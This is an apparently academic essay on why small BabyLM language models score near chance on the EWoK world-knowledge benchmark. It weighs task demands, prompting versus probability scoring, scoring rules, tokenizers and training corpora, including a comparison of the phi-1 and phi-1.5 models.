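Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy argued in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) that a model's probabilities directly reflect what it has learned about language, while a question in words also requires the model to interpret the question. Hu and Frank argue that such added demands affect the least capable models most, and they found this pattern in most of their comparisons. If it extends to models with 30 million parameters, their failures are the weakest evidence of missing understanding. Hu and Frank also warn, citing Samuel Bowman's *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), that understating what models can do is dangerous, as overstating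 it is.

This argument has a gap for EWoK, whose main score already comes from probabilities, the method Hu and Frank class as low in demands. However, *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that measuring probabilities had no consistent advantage over prompting on inferences about what a speaker implies. Still, anyone who thinks small models have masked knowledge has to find an obstacle other than a confusing question.

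Millière and Rathkopf describe two candidates, one of which is a limit on computation. They cite an experimental model that can refine its internal state repeatedly before it answers. In one test sentence, somebody tries to fit glow sticks into jars and has to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds of refinement, the model gives "jars" the higher probability, but after more rounds it gives the higher probability to "glow sticks", the correct answer. A model without this design has no extra rounds in which to correct itself. But a small model that had never learned to use extra rounds would gain nothing from them, so this example doesn't show that BabyLM models have hidden knowledge.

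The other candidate is interference between mechanisms. Researchers have found networks that contained a general method for modular addition (arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock) but still did badly on new problems because memorised answers interfered. Later training removed the memorised answers. A small language model might also have a weak grasp of turning and a strong habit of repeating recent words, which gives the wrong answers on the piano item. If so, scores should rise on items where repeating recent words doesn't lead to the wrong answer.

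*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) makes a related comparison with cognitive biases, the predictable errors in human judgement. People make these errors regularly, and we don't conclude that they can't reason. This defence fits a model that is reliably wrong on some kinds of item, and so scores below 50% on them, but it does little to defend a model that scores about 50% on every kind.

### Is uncombined knowledge a lack of understanding?

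Suppose a model has learned that ice goes with melting and pans go with heat, but can't work out what happens to a particular ice cube in a particular pan. By EWoK's standard, this is the model's failure, not a flaw in the test, because EWoK is meant to test more than word associations.

Millière and Rathkopf's account supports the same conclusion. They argue that a model that does sums by looking them up in a giant table of memorised answers is not competent at addition, because it can't handle a sum that isn't in the table. They also propose that a demand is separate from the ability under test only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of that ability. Applying a concept to a new situation is hardly independent of understanding the concept. So if a model knows the relevant facts but can't combine them, the problem is not one of elicitation, and changing the wording or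 scoring of the test would not fix it.

It is less clear what to call the missing ability. Millière and Rathkopf recount a dispute over letter puzzles, in which a model has to see how one string of letters changes and apply the same change to another. One team found that large models did as well as people or better, but the models' performance fell when a second team rearranged the alphabet. The second team concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. The first team replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without software tools. The teams disagree about whether to hold poor counting against the models.

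A model might do badly on EWoK because it is poor at using any context, whether about pianos, friendships or an invented rule about imaginary animals. It would then lack the ability to follow a text, and "no world knowledge" would be the wrong description. If it instead combined facts well in social situations but badly in spatial ones, it would be fair to say that it lacks spatial understanding. In both cases, the model doesn't understand the situation the item describes.

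### What a model must do to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give a more exact account of what it takes to have an ability. They use the example of a man called Kevin telling Ming vases from forgeries. He has to succeed reliably, because one right answer could be luck. He can fail in bad light and still have the ability, but he doesn't have it if he succeeds only because the forgeries happen to be in worse condition.

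They conclude that a model has a capability if there are some conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it "tries". In their behavioural test, a model is trying to add if its answer changes when "23 + 34" becomes "24 + 34" and stays the same when "what is" becomes "what is the sum of". Trying in this sense doesn't imply a will or an intention. A similar test is possible with EWoK. Changing "turns left" to "turns right" should reverse the model's preference, and swapping Ali for another person or the piano for another object should not. Each EWoK template is filled in five ways, which provides swaps of the second kind.

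A model whose probabilities barely change with the context isn't trying in this sense. Harding and Sharadin say evaluators should discard such outputs and judge ability from the rest. For a model near chance on EWoK, that could leave very few outputs to judge. They suggest that evaluators in this position also look at the model's internal states.

Whether an ability that appears only after fine-tuning belongs to the original model depends partly on what we mean by "the model". Harding and Sharadin define a model as its architecture and parameters. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so by their definition the ability belongs to a new model. But they also say that if fine-tuning takes very little computation compared with the original training, success is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. The BabyLM organisers defend their use of fine-tuning similarly, arguing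 that training on a single GLUE task adds little to a model's general command of language.

Firestone is more willing to credit models with an ability. Many image-recognition networks label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. When other researchers trained networks on images whose textures didn't help identify the object, those networks relied on shape and answered "cat". Firestone infers that the original networks had been able to use shape all along and that their training had never required it. But this result shows only what such an architecture can learn, not what the original networks had learned. The organisers' claim concerns what models learn from 100 million words, so an ability that comes from new training doesn't refute it.

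Improvement after a little fine-tuning doesn't by itself show that a model already understood the concepts. If every EWoK item were as long as the piano item, the correct pairings of all 4,374 items would come to about 140,000 words, or 1.4% of a 10-million-word corpus. Fine-tuning on a tenth of them would take very little training, yet it could still teach a model what "left" and "right" mean. A better criterion is whether the model also improves on concepts that the examples leave out. If a model improved on left and right after fine-tuning only on items about helping and deceiving, that would be good evidence that it already knew something about left and right.

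### Can a claim of competence fail?

A strong objection to the task-demand argument is that it can make a claim of competence compatible with every possible result, and therefore uninformative about the model. Defenders of the claim can blame any failure on some task demand, and if the model still fails once researchers remove that demand, they can propose another.

This objection applies to the definition that Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners use, which credits a model with an ability if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions. However many conditions researchers try, they might have missed the right one. The definition also makes success easy to rig, for example with a prompt that contains the answer. Requiring the model to be trying excludes rigged successes, but researchers could still keep searching for more favorable conditions.

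Developmental psychologists have dealt with the problem by making claims about task demands that are specific enough to be proved wrong. Infants who seem to know about a hidden toy often don't retrieve it, and the standard explanation was that they lack the skill of dealing with one object to reach another. To test this, researchers put toys behind transparent and opaque barriers, which require the same skill. Infants did better when they could see the toy, so lacking that skill couldn't fully explain their failures. Defenders of the explanation could answer that infants may have reached for the visible toy without noticing the transparent barrier. Shinskey and Munakata (2001), in *Detecting Transparent Barriers*, therefore designed a task in which infants had to notice the barrier, and reported clear evidence against the explanation.

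Someone who thinks EWoK's written style keeps a model from showing its spatial knowledge can predict that scores will rise when researchers rewrite the items as speech to a child. If scores don't rise, the written style is no longer a good explanation for the low scores.

Each such failure makes it more likely that the knowledge is missing. Suppose we begin by thinking it equally likely that a model lacks the knowledge and that one of five obstacles is hiding it. If the obstacles are equally likely, each starts with a probability of 10%, and missing knowledge starts with 50%. If researchers properly remove three obstacles, one at a time, and the score never changes, the remaining two have 20% between them. The probability that the knowledge is missing rises to 50/70, or about 71%. After a fourth failure, it rises to about 83%. This works only if the list of obstacles is fixed in advance.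 If defenders of the elicitation explanation can add a new obstacle after every failure, the probability may never rise.

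## Would another way of asking or scoring show more?

A near-chance score might come from how evaluators ask the question, or from the rule that turns the model's probabilities into right or wrong answers. Researchers can change either without retraining the model, so these explanations are the easiest to check.

### Asking in words

In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy tested six models on the same material in two ways. To test subject-verb agreement, for example, they compared the probabilities of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They also measured a prompted judgement, in which they numbered the two sentences, asked the model which was better English, and compared the probabilities of "1" and "2". They wrote three prompts for each task, none with worked examples.

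Hu and Levy ran four experiments in which models predicted the last word of a sentence, chose the more plausible of two last words (an archer releases an arrow or an interview), judged sentences one at a time, and chose the more grammatical of two sentences. Reading the models' probabilities directly gave the best result in nearly every case. One exception was the smallest model, Flan-T5 small, which predicted last words best when the prompt addressed it as a writing assistant. It has 80 million parameters, about the size of a BabyLM model, but its developers had trained it on far more text and then on a large collection of written instructions. Hu and Levy concluded that failing a prompted question isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

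Hu and Frank then asked whether the method matters more for weaker models. They tested 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters on four tasks, using both a more demanding and a less demanding method for each task.

| Task | More demanding method | Less demanding method | Did the gap shrink as models grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a pattern of digits | Write the answer | Compare listed answers | Yes (p = 0.009) |
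| Solve a trick question | Write the answer | Compare the right answer with the tempting one | Not significantly |
| Predict the last word of a passage | Answer a question about it | Read the word's probability | Yes (p = 0.005) |
| Spot the grammatical sentence | Answer "1" or "2" | Compare the sentences' probabilities | Yes, narrowly (p = 0.046) |

The gap also shrank during training. Hu and Frank tested one 7-billion-parameter model on the digit and last-word tasks at ten points in its training, and in both tasks the ability appeared earlier with the less demanding method.

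Hu and Frank's study gives little support for extending the trend down to models with 30 million parameters. They left out models as small as GPT-2 because they wanted models that performed reasonably well. In Pythia, a family of five models from 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, the gap hardly changed with size. Hu and Frank suspect this is because Pythia was trained on about 207 billion tokens, roughly a tenth as much text as the others. The 100-million-word BabyLM corpus comes to roughly 130 million tokens, more than a thousand times fewer, so BabyLM models are closer in amount of training data to Pythia than to the families that follow the trend.

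### EWoK as a questionnaire

*Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)* reports two prompted versions of the test alongside log-probability scoring. In the choice version, the model sees both contexts and one target, and answers "1" or "2". In the rating version, it sees one context followed by one target and rates from 1 to 5 how much sense the scenario makes. The researchers included two worked examples in the prompts and allowed only the permitted numbers as output, because this combination gave the best prompted results of those they tried.

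Log-probability scoring still did better than prompting in nearly all cases, with a larger gap in smaller models. Many models gave the same rating whatever the prompt contained. The usual scoring rule gives equal ratings half credit, which hides this problem. Ivanova and colleagues also calculated a strict score in which ties earn nothing.

| Model | Log-probability score | Strict rating score |
|---|---|---|
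| Falcon-7B | 72.3 | 0.3 |
| MPT-7B | 73.3 | 2.1 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 80.1 | 35.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.5 | 39.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 78.4 | 51.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 77.5 | 58.8 |

A model that picked ratings at random would get about 40% on the strict score, since a fifth of its comparisons would tie and it would get half of the rest right. MPT-7B got only 2.1% because it kept giving the same number. With half credit for ties, its rating score would be close to 50%. It scores 73.3% on EWoK when scored by its probabilities, so the chance-level rating score would clearly come from the method of asking. Anyone who saw only the rating score might conclude that MPT-7B knew nothing about the situations described.

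People's answers depended much less on the format. In a pilot study, the results from ratings and from direct choices correlated at 0.96.

### When prompting does as well or better

Two studies from late 2026 show that prompting isn't always weaker than comparing probabilities. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 models of 0.6 billion to 35 billion parameters on where emphasis belongs in a sentence. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a fine answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?", but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Comparing probabilities beat chance in every model and beat prompting in the smaller ones. But in the Gemma 4 models with 12 billion parameters or more, asking which sentence was better gave much higher scores than comparing probabilities. The largest of them reached 95.3% with one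 of the prompts.

Pasternak argues that models seldom produce emphasis marks unless the text calls for them, so any sentence containing them gets a low probability. This obscures the smaller difference between a well-placed mark and a badly placed one. To test this explanation, Pasternak replaced the capitals and bold type with random punctuation, which a model is even less likely to write. Scores from probabilities fell further than scores from the choice prompts, and the number of cases in which a choice prompt did significantly better rose from five to twelve.

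Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, scored 19 models on 1,444 Ukrainian minimal pairs. They asked every prompted question twice, with the two sentences in opposite orders. Ten models picked the same sentence both times on fewer than 5% of pairs, so they nearly always chose the same letter, A or B, regardless of which sentence it labelled. Only four models picked the same sentence on more than 60% of pairs, the researchers' threshold for a fair comparison between prompting and probabilities. Three of these showed no significant difference between the two methods, and the fourth did slightly better by probability. All four had at least 4 billion parameters and extra training in following instructions.

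### What this means for BabyLM scores

BabyLM's EWoK scores already come from probabilities, so the prompting studies don't explain why they are near chance. Those studies do mean that we would learn little about these models from a prompted version of EWoK, since prompting would probably make the test harder without removing any existing difficulty.

Hu and Levy also make a proposal that favours the missing-knowledge explanation. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that a language model's failures directly reflect a lack of competence, since the model computes its probabilities in the same way every time and extra time wouldn't help it. Hu and Levy reply that if there is a distinction to draw, a model's competence lies in the probabilities it assigns to text and its performance in how it answers prompts. If we accept that proposal, a BabyLM model's near-chance EWoK score measures its competence,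 and the defence that works for MPT-7B doesn't apply.

Pasternak's results suggest that probabilities can understate what a model has learned when the test sentences are unlike anything it would normally write. EWoK's sentences are unlike most of the BabyLM corpus. But Pasternak compared the probabilities of two different sentences after the same context, whereas EWoK compares the probability of the same sentence after two different contexts, which cancels out how unusual the sentence is. An unfamiliar style could still make the context harder to use. If it does, switching to prompts wouldn't help with models this small, and evaluators would have to rewrite the items.

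### Examples in the prompt

The usual way to help a model with an unfamiliar task is a few-shot prompt, which puts some solved examples before the question. The examples don't change the model's parameters, so they help only if the model learned during training to pick up a pattern from earlier text and continue it. Researchers call this ability in-context learning.

The BabyLM organisers considered prompting again in 2025, as an alternative to fine-tuning on GLUE that would take less compute, but Charpentier and colleagues concluded that the training data was too limited for robust in-context learning to emerge. Citing *In-context learning and induction heads* (2022), by Catherine Olsson and colleagues, they give a likely reason: in-context learning requires induction heads, which develop only after 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens of training. An induction head is a part of a network that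 finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes whatever followed it more probable. After "Ali Khan … Ali", for example, it would raise the probability of "Khan".

The Strict track's cap on training, counting repeats, comes to about 1.3 billion tokens, around half the lower threshold. The Strict-Small cap is about 5% of that threshold. These thresholds come from ordinary training runs, and Charpentier and colleagues hope that more efficient methods will produce the same mechanisms from less text. But until someone shows that a BabyLM model can learn from a prompt, its failure on a few-shot test is almost no evidence about its knowledge of the world. Even MPT-7B kept returning the same rating when it had two worked examples in its prompt.

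### Irrelevant text that helps

Adding text to a prompt can raise a small model's score for reasons unrelated to the text's content. Wasserman and Beauchemin (2026), in *Right Tool, Right Job*, found this with MéTRON-FR, a 125-million-parameter model they trained on 92 million words of French for the Strict track. To test it on three English GLUE tasks, they put a list of French–English word pairs before each question. Scores seemed to rise by five to nine points, as if the model were using the translations.

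They then repeated the test with two kinds of useless list. One contained French–English pairs unrelated to the question, and the other paired English words with themselves. They also kept the French answer wording the same throughout, because the original comparison had changed both the wording and the list.

| Text before the question | BoolQ | RTE | MNLI | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2 | 54.0 | 32.2 | 43.8 |
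| Relevant word pairs | 49.2 | 54.0 | 35.2 | 46.1 |
| Unrelated word pairs | 50.0 | 54.0 | 35.2 | 46.4 |
| English words paired with themselves | 48.2 | 54.0 | 34.0 | 45.4 |

The unrelated pairs helped as much as the relevant ones, so the model wasn't using the translations. Part of the original gain had come from the change in answer wording. The remaining two or three points are also doubtful evidence of any ability. BoolQ and RTE have two possible answers and MNLI has three, so guessing would average about 44% across them. All four means are within about two points of that. RTE's score is the same in every row, which suggests that the model gave the same answers there whatever came before the question.

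If someone reports that a hint or a definition raises a small model's EWoK score, that score should be compared with the model's score when it is given irrelevant text of the same length, just as medical trials compare a drug with a placebo.

### Four rules for one item

Log-probability scoring also leaves choices open. EWoK's designers fix the target and vary the context. An evaluator could instead fix the context and ask which of the two targets is more probable after it. Take an item built from one of EWoK's templates:

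- Context 1 (C1): Maria dropped the cup.
- Context 2 (C2): Maria lifted the cup.
- Target 1 (T1): The cup is moving toward the ground.
- Target 2 (T2): The cup is moving away from the ground.

Suppose each word and the full stop is one token, so that T1 has eight tokens and T2 has nine. A model might give these log-probabilities, invented for the example:

| | After C1 (dropped) | After C2 (lifted) |
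|---|---|---|
| T1 (toward) | −24.0 | −24.6 |
| T2 (away from) | −25.2 | −25.0 |

The model gets both comparisons right when the target is fixed. When the context is fixed, it chooses the "toward" sentence both times because that sentence is more probable in general, so it gets only half a point.

T2 is at a disadvantage partly because it is longer. Length normalisation is meant to correct for this by dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens. After "dropped", T1 averages −3.00 per token and T2 averages −2.80. After "lifted", the averages are −3.08 and −2.78. T2 ("away from") now scores higher both times. The score is still half a point, but the result of each comparison is reversed.

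Another correction subtracts how probable each target is in general, which evaluators can estimate by scoring it without a context. If T1 alone has a log-probability of −26.0 and T2 alone has −27.0, the contexts change them by these amounts:

| | After C1 (dropped) | After C2 (lifted) |
|---|---|---|
| T1 (toward) | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| T2 (away from) | +1.8 | +2.0 |

The model now chooses correctly both times, but this depends on a good estimate of the general probabilities. With these numbers, the correction gives the right answers only if T1 comes out between 0.4 and 1.2 more probable than T2 when scored alone. A small model's probability for a sentence with nothing before it may not be that reliable.

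Length normalisation can change results a lot. One part of the Ukrainian test covered the vocative, the form a name takes when a speaker addresses someone, which is often longer than the ordinary form. Babarytskyi and colleagues found that a model adapted to Ukrainian scored 56% on the vocative by total log-probability and 95% after normalisation. But normalisation lowered the average score of all 19 models on subject–verb agreement from 95.1% to 88.6%, so it isn't better in general.

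Neither correction can change a score computed with EWoK's own rule, because each comparison has the same target on both sides. If BabyLM uses that rule, the corrections can't change its scores either.

### A rule that could reveal more

Scores from fixing the target and fixing the context can differ by at most half a point on an item. A full point under either rule requires the two correct pairings to have a higher combined log-probability than the two wrong ones, and a score of zero requires the reverse. In the cup example, the correct pairings add up to −49.0 and the wrong ones to −49.8.

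This sum could itself be used as a scoring rule, and it might detect knowledge that the usual rule misses. In the version of the piano item that earned only half a point, the opening words "The piano is" affected the score more than the model's small, correct response to "left" and "right" did. In the sum, those opening words count once on each side and cancel, so the correct pairings come out ahead by 0.4 and the model passes.

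If all of a model's items looked like that one, the model would score 50% under the usual rule and 100% under the combined rule. A guesser would average 50% under both. I expect no real model is so extreme, but training on very little text could plausibly produce a weak response to the decisive words and a larger, irrelevant response to the rest of the context.

The same arithmetic applies in the Ukrainian study, where a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model picked the same sentence in both orders on only 19% of pairs, yet had a prompted accuracy of 84.6%. A constant preference for one letter can't by itself raise accuracy to that level, although Babarytskyi and colleagues treat the figure as a by-product of such a preference. They calculated accuracy by averaging over the two orders, and the preference helps the correct sentence in one order and hurts it equally in the other. The model probably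 did respond to the sentences, but much more strongly to their position.

BabyLM entrants upload the answers their models chose but not the probabilities, so the leaderboard files aren't enough to calculate the combined score. But they can show whether it is worth calculating. A model that guesses at random earns half a point on about half of the items. If a model earns half a point on far more items than that, it is responding to something in the contexts that has little to do with the targets, and it is a good candidate for rescoring.

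### Which comparison does BabyLM make?

The Challenge's published reports don't make clear whether EWoK scoring keeps the context or the target fixed. Charpentier and colleagues briefly compare EWoK to picking the right continuation, which suggests a fixed context. But tied scores inflated EWoK results in 2024, which suggests a fixed target, since two different targets would hardly ever tie. The organisers have rewritten the code since then.

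Counting the probability of the context can also change the score. It makes no difference when the context is fixed, because the context is then the same on both sides, but it could distort the result when the target is fixed. If "Maria dropped the cup" is much more probable than "Maria lifted the cup", the text containing "dropped" gets the higher probability whatever the target is, and the model earns half a point. Over a whole test, this would pull the score towards 50% for any model in which such differences between contexts outweighed its knowledge. Nothing in the published accounts indicates that BabyLM's code does this, but a paper that reports an EWoK score should specify which tokens it counted and what it held fixed.

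### Scoring one hidden word at a time

With masked models, the score also depends on how much text the evaluator hides at a time. If a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits "untrustworthy" into "un" and "trustworthy", and the evaluator hides only one piece, the other piece makes it much easier to guess. Hiding the whole word avoids this problem. Hu and Levy hid one whole word at a time when they scored sentences with the Flan-T5 models, which also learn by filling in gaps.

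GPT-BERT can predict either the next word or a hidden one, so it is useful for comparing scoring methods. Charpentier and colleagues trained three versions at each of two corpus sizes, with different mixtures of next-word and hidden-word prediction, and scored all six in both modes. Scoring by hidden-word prediction gave all six a higher average on the language tasks.

| Training words | Main training method | Average, gap-filling mode | Average, next-word mode |
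|---|---|---|---|
| 100M | Next-word prediction | 62.0 | 60.2 |
| 100M | Even mixture | 62.7 | 60.1 |
| 100M | Gap-filling | 63.0 | 57.8 |
| 10M | Next-word prediction | 56.7 | 56.1 |
| 10M | Even mixture | 57.3 | 54.3 |
| 10M | Gap-filling | 57.3 | 54.0 |

So the same parameters can produce averages up to 5.2 points apart. These averages combine several tasks, and Charpentier and colleagues don't report EWoK separately for each mode, so we can't tell whether GPT-BERT's EWoK score changes between modes. Other researchers could check this, because the six models are public. If one of them scored near chance in next-word mode and clearly above chance in gap-filling mode, that would be direct evidence that the scoring method can hide what a BabyLM model has learned.

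### The choice of tokenizer

Wasserman and Beauchemin argue that the tokenizer can affect the score more than ability does when a test compares the probabilities of one-word answers. When they retrained their French model on the same corpus with a vocabulary of 16,000 tokens instead of 50,000, its GLUE-based score fell from 46.1% to 43.5%. An earlier model with the smaller vocabulary, trained on a different corpus, had scored 43.3%.

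The drop of 2.6 points is smaller than the noise in the experiment. The model that scored 46.1% was a rebuild of one that had scored 51.0%, and the only difference was the order of the sentences in the training text. If reordering the sentences can change the score by 4.9 points, a single pair of runs can't show that the tokenizer changed it by 2.6.

All six of their models together give somewhat better evidence that the tokenizer matters. The two with the smaller vocabulary have the lowest scores, and the other four range from 46.1% to 51.0%. If the tokenizer made no difference, those two would come last about one time in 15. That is suggestive, but several training runs with each tokenizer would be much more convincing. The French model's EWoK score stayed near chance with both tokenizers.

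Charpentier and colleagues mention a much larger effect on EWoK itself. They say that one 2025 paper improved its EWoK score by about 20% by splitting words into meaningful parts, such as stems and endings, but they don't give the scores or say whether the 20% is relative. A relative gain of that size would raise a model from 50% to about 60%, roughly level with the best score on the 2026 Strict leaderboard. Changing the tokenizer also requires a new training run, so even a confirmed gain might mean that the model had learned more from its text, rather than that the old tokenizer had masked what it knew.

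## Was the knowledge in the training text, and does adding it help?

No scoring method can bring out knowledge that a model never had the chance to learn. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* offers two explanations for the near-chance scores of 2024. The BabyLM corpus may not contain the knowledge that EWoK tests, or current architectures may learn grammar more readily than they learn how concepts and physical properties relate to each other. Better text should raise the scores much more if the problem is the corpus than if it is the architecture.

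### Why obvious facts are rare in writing

People rarely write down what they expect everyone to know, which researchers call reporting bias. Writers have more reason to mention a banana's colour when it is green or black than when it is yellow. In *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, Ivanova and colleagues warn that this bias could make even very easy items hard for language models. They blame it for earlier models' poor results on physical and perceptual knowledge.

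Reporting bias makes some facts rare in text, and rarity matters far more in a small corpus. Suppose writers state a fact about turning once in every 20 million words on average. A trillion-word corpus would then contain about 50,000 statements of it, and a 100-million-word corpus about five. A 10-million-word corpus would have a 61% chance of containing none.

The results of the 20 larger models partly fit this account. They averaged 86% on social interactions and 84% on social properties, but 63% on physical relations and 62% on spatial relations. People often write about helping and insulting each other, but rarely about which side of someone a piano is on. The exception is material dynamics, a physical domain in which the models averaged 82%. One of its templates tests whether a model matches folding with fabric and pouring with liquid. A model can learn from text that "pour" goes with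 "liquid" even if nobody states that liquids pour.

### What the vocabulary filter guarantees

The organisers tried to make the test fair by removing items with unfamiliar words. According to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, they kept a test example only if every word in it appeared at least twice in each of two corpora, the 10-million-word corpus and a separate corpus of text and images.

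The filter requires only two occurrences of each word, and it checks each word separately. A corpus could contain "piano" hundreds of times and "turns left" dozens of times without a single passage in which a turn changes the side an object is on. Every word in the item would pass the filter, but the corpus would contain no direct evidence about the relation.

The filter also uses the organisers' own corpora. Entrants may train on different text, which may not contain the listed words at all.

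### More of the same text

All eight pairs of models in the earlier comparison scored higher with 100 million words than with 10 million. The organisers drew the smaller corpus at random from the larger one, so for entrants who used the official text, the extra 90 million words were the same kind of text. The gain is therefore hard to explain if the corpus contains nothing relevant to EWoK. Some of it may come from a better general ability to use context, and some from longer training, since the rules allow ten times as much in the larger track, but the models must still have learned something useful from the text.

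Scores during training follow a similar pattern. Charpentier and colleagues required entrants in 2025 to submit copies of their models saved after every million words of training up to 10 million, every 10 million up to 100 million, and every 100 million up to a billion. They found that both BLiMP and EWoK scores generally improved during training. The EWoK curves cover a much narrower range, on charts marked from 47% to 57.5%, while the BLiMP charts run from 50% to 80%.

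A single point on an EWoK curve is weak evidence because the saved copies needed only a quick evaluation on a fifth of the data. That is about 1,500 comparisons if the test set was the same size as in 2024, and random guessing on that many would usually score between 47.5% and 52.5%. An upward trend shared by many models is better evidence than any one curve.

These saved models could also help distinguish between the organisers' two explanations. Training on the official 100-million-word corpus covers all the text in the first pass, and the remaining nine passes add no new facts. If a model's EWoK score rises mainly during those later passes, the evidence was already in the corpus and the model was slow to learn from it. The charts don't give exact figures, but other researchers could test this because entrants had to make the saved models public.

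### Different kinds of text

Changing the type of training text has made little difference at 10 million words. In *What Should Baby Models Read?*, Yam and Paek (2024) trained models on four corpora of that size: speech to children, Project Gutenberg books, the official BabyLM mixture, and TinyStories, synthetic stories that use only words a three- or four-year-old would understand. The table averages their results for four models with 18 million to 97 million parameters.

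| Training text (10M words) | BLiMP | EWoK |
|---|---|---|
| BabyLM mixture | 64.5 | 50.2 |
| Project Gutenberg books | 62.7 | 50.5 |
| Speech to children | 58.6 | 50.4 |
| TinyStories | 56.2 | 50.3 |

The choice of text changed the grammar score by more than eight points but the EWoK score by only 0.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yam and Paek suggest that simple stories don't cover the knowledge that EWoK tests, but models trained on much richer books did no better. More parameters didn't help either: on the BabyLM mixture, a model with 18 million parameters scored 49.7% and one with 705 million scored 50.6%. All four corpora may lack the knowledge, or 10 million words of any of them may be too few. Yam and Paek also trained for only four passes through each corpus, so longer training might have revealed differences.

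Pictures might supply some of what writers leave out. The 2024 BabyLM Challenge provided a corpus with 2.9 million images. Half of its 100 million words were captions, and the rest came from the usual sources. Captions describe what is visible, so they should have less reporting bias than ordinary writing. Yet the leading image-text models in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* scored 50.7% to 52.7% on EWoK, about the same as the best text-only baseline, which scored 51.9%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of images, because the captions replaced half of the ordinary text and the models had different architectures. Still pictures also can't show how the piano's position relative to Ali changes when Ali turns.

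### What one child hears

In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained four kinds of model on transcripts of speech recorded in the homes of 20 English-speaking families with young children. The transcripts ranged from about 1,000 tokens for one family to 725,000 for another, and totaled 2.8 million. The researchers trained the models on each family's speech separately, on mixtures of several families' speech, and on all of it together, with five runs each.

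Training on more text improved grammar scores but not EWoK scores. One model averaged 55.2% on a grammar test when trained on text from a single family and 67.1% when trained on text from all 20, while its EWoK score went from 50.2% to 50.1%. Across all 100 combinations of model and training text, average EWoK scores stayed between 49.7% and 50.4%. That range includes models trained on the smallest transcript, which had 1,170 tokens. A model can learn almost nothing about the world from so little text, so the EWoK score couldn't distinguish models trained on more text from models that almost certainly lacked world knowledge.

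These scores are closer to 50% than random guessing would typically produce. On the full EWoK dataset, the average of five runs of random guessing would typically differ from 50% by about 0.24 points, and by more on a filtered set. The averages for the 20 families have a standard deviation of only 0.10 to 0.16 points, depending on the kind of model. One explanation is that the models often favour the same context for both targets. If so, the combined scoring rule might reveal more.

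Feng and colleagues also trained models on 10 million to 200 million words of TinyDialogues, a set of conversations between children and adults written by GPT-4. This time EWoK scores rose by about the same amount each time the amount of text doubled. They suggest that speech at home may be too narrow to teach a model about the wider world, and that synthetic dialogue may have richer and more varied content.

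The printed examples also suggest that the synthetic dialogues put more of their meaning into words than the recordings do. In one recording, a mother says "Put it in the oven for baby and me" and then "Let's try to put it on." The child can see what "it" is, but a model reading the transcript can't. In a synthetic dialogue, a child says "The box is empty so I'll fill it up!", which states how "empty" and "fill" are related.

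Still, this comparison doesn't show that the synthetic text is better for EWoK. The models trained on home recordings saw at most 2.8 million tokens, while those trained on synthetic dialogues saw at least 10 million words. Scores might stay flat up to several million words and then start to rise on either kind of text. Training models on 2.8 million tokens of synthetic dialogue would settle this and would take little compute.

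### Same model, different reading

The clearest evidence that the training text matters comes from two larger models, Microsoft's phi-1 and its successor phi-1.5. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)* reports that phi-1 scored 52.2% on EWoK and phi-1.5 scored 72.7%. Phi-1 is far larger than the BabyLM models, but it scored about the same as the larger GPT-BERT baseline of 2025.

The gap between the two phi models can't come from their size or design. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (Li, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) describes the architecture of phi-1.5 as "exactly the same" as that of phi-1, and *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives matching details for phi-1.

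| | phi-1 | phi-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.3 billion | 1.3 billion |
| Layers | 24 | 24 |
| Training text | About 7 billion tokens of code, Python textbooks and exercises | The same text plus about 20 billion tokens of synthetic textbook-style writing |
| Length of training | About 51 billion tokens, then fine-tuning on exercises | 150 billion tokens |
| EWoK | 52.2 | 72.7 |

Li and colleagues created the new text to teach common sense and general knowledge, including daily activities and other people's thoughts. They chose 20,000 topics to cover.

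Phi-1.5 also trained on about three times as many tokens as phi-1, but fewer of them came from phi-1's data. That data made up 20% of phi-1.5's training, or 30 billion tokens, compared with the 51 billion that phi-1 processed. Phi-1.5's other 120 billion tokens came from the new text, so the new text is the most likely source of the improvement.

It is less clear what the new text taught. Phi-1 was trained mostly on code, so it may have failed because it was poor at everyday English, whether or not it had knowledge of the world. A good comparison is a model of the same design that was trained on ordinary English, which Li and colleagues made using only filtered web pages and code. It scored 60.4% on WinoGrande, a common-sense test on which guessing would score 50%, while phi-1.5 scored 73.4%. This suggests that text written to explain things teaches more common sense than ordinary web pages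 do. But Ivanova and colleagues didn't include that model among the 20 they tested on EWoK.

Phi-1.5 can't have memorised the published EWoK items, because the model came out in 2023 and the dataset in 2024. But its score ranged from 68.6% to 75.6% depending on which names, objects and places filled the templates. The score of a model with a firm grasp of the concepts should vary less.

The phi models show what text can do when the new training data is 20 billion tokens, about 150 times the official 100-million-word BabyLM corpus. They don't show that 100 million words of similar writing would be enough.

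### Is the architecture at fault?

Phi-1.5 is a transformer, the standard design for language models and the one most BabyLM entrants use. Its score rules out the strongest form of the organisers' second explanation, that transformers can't learn these relations from text. Transformers may still need much more text to learn these relations than to learn grammar.

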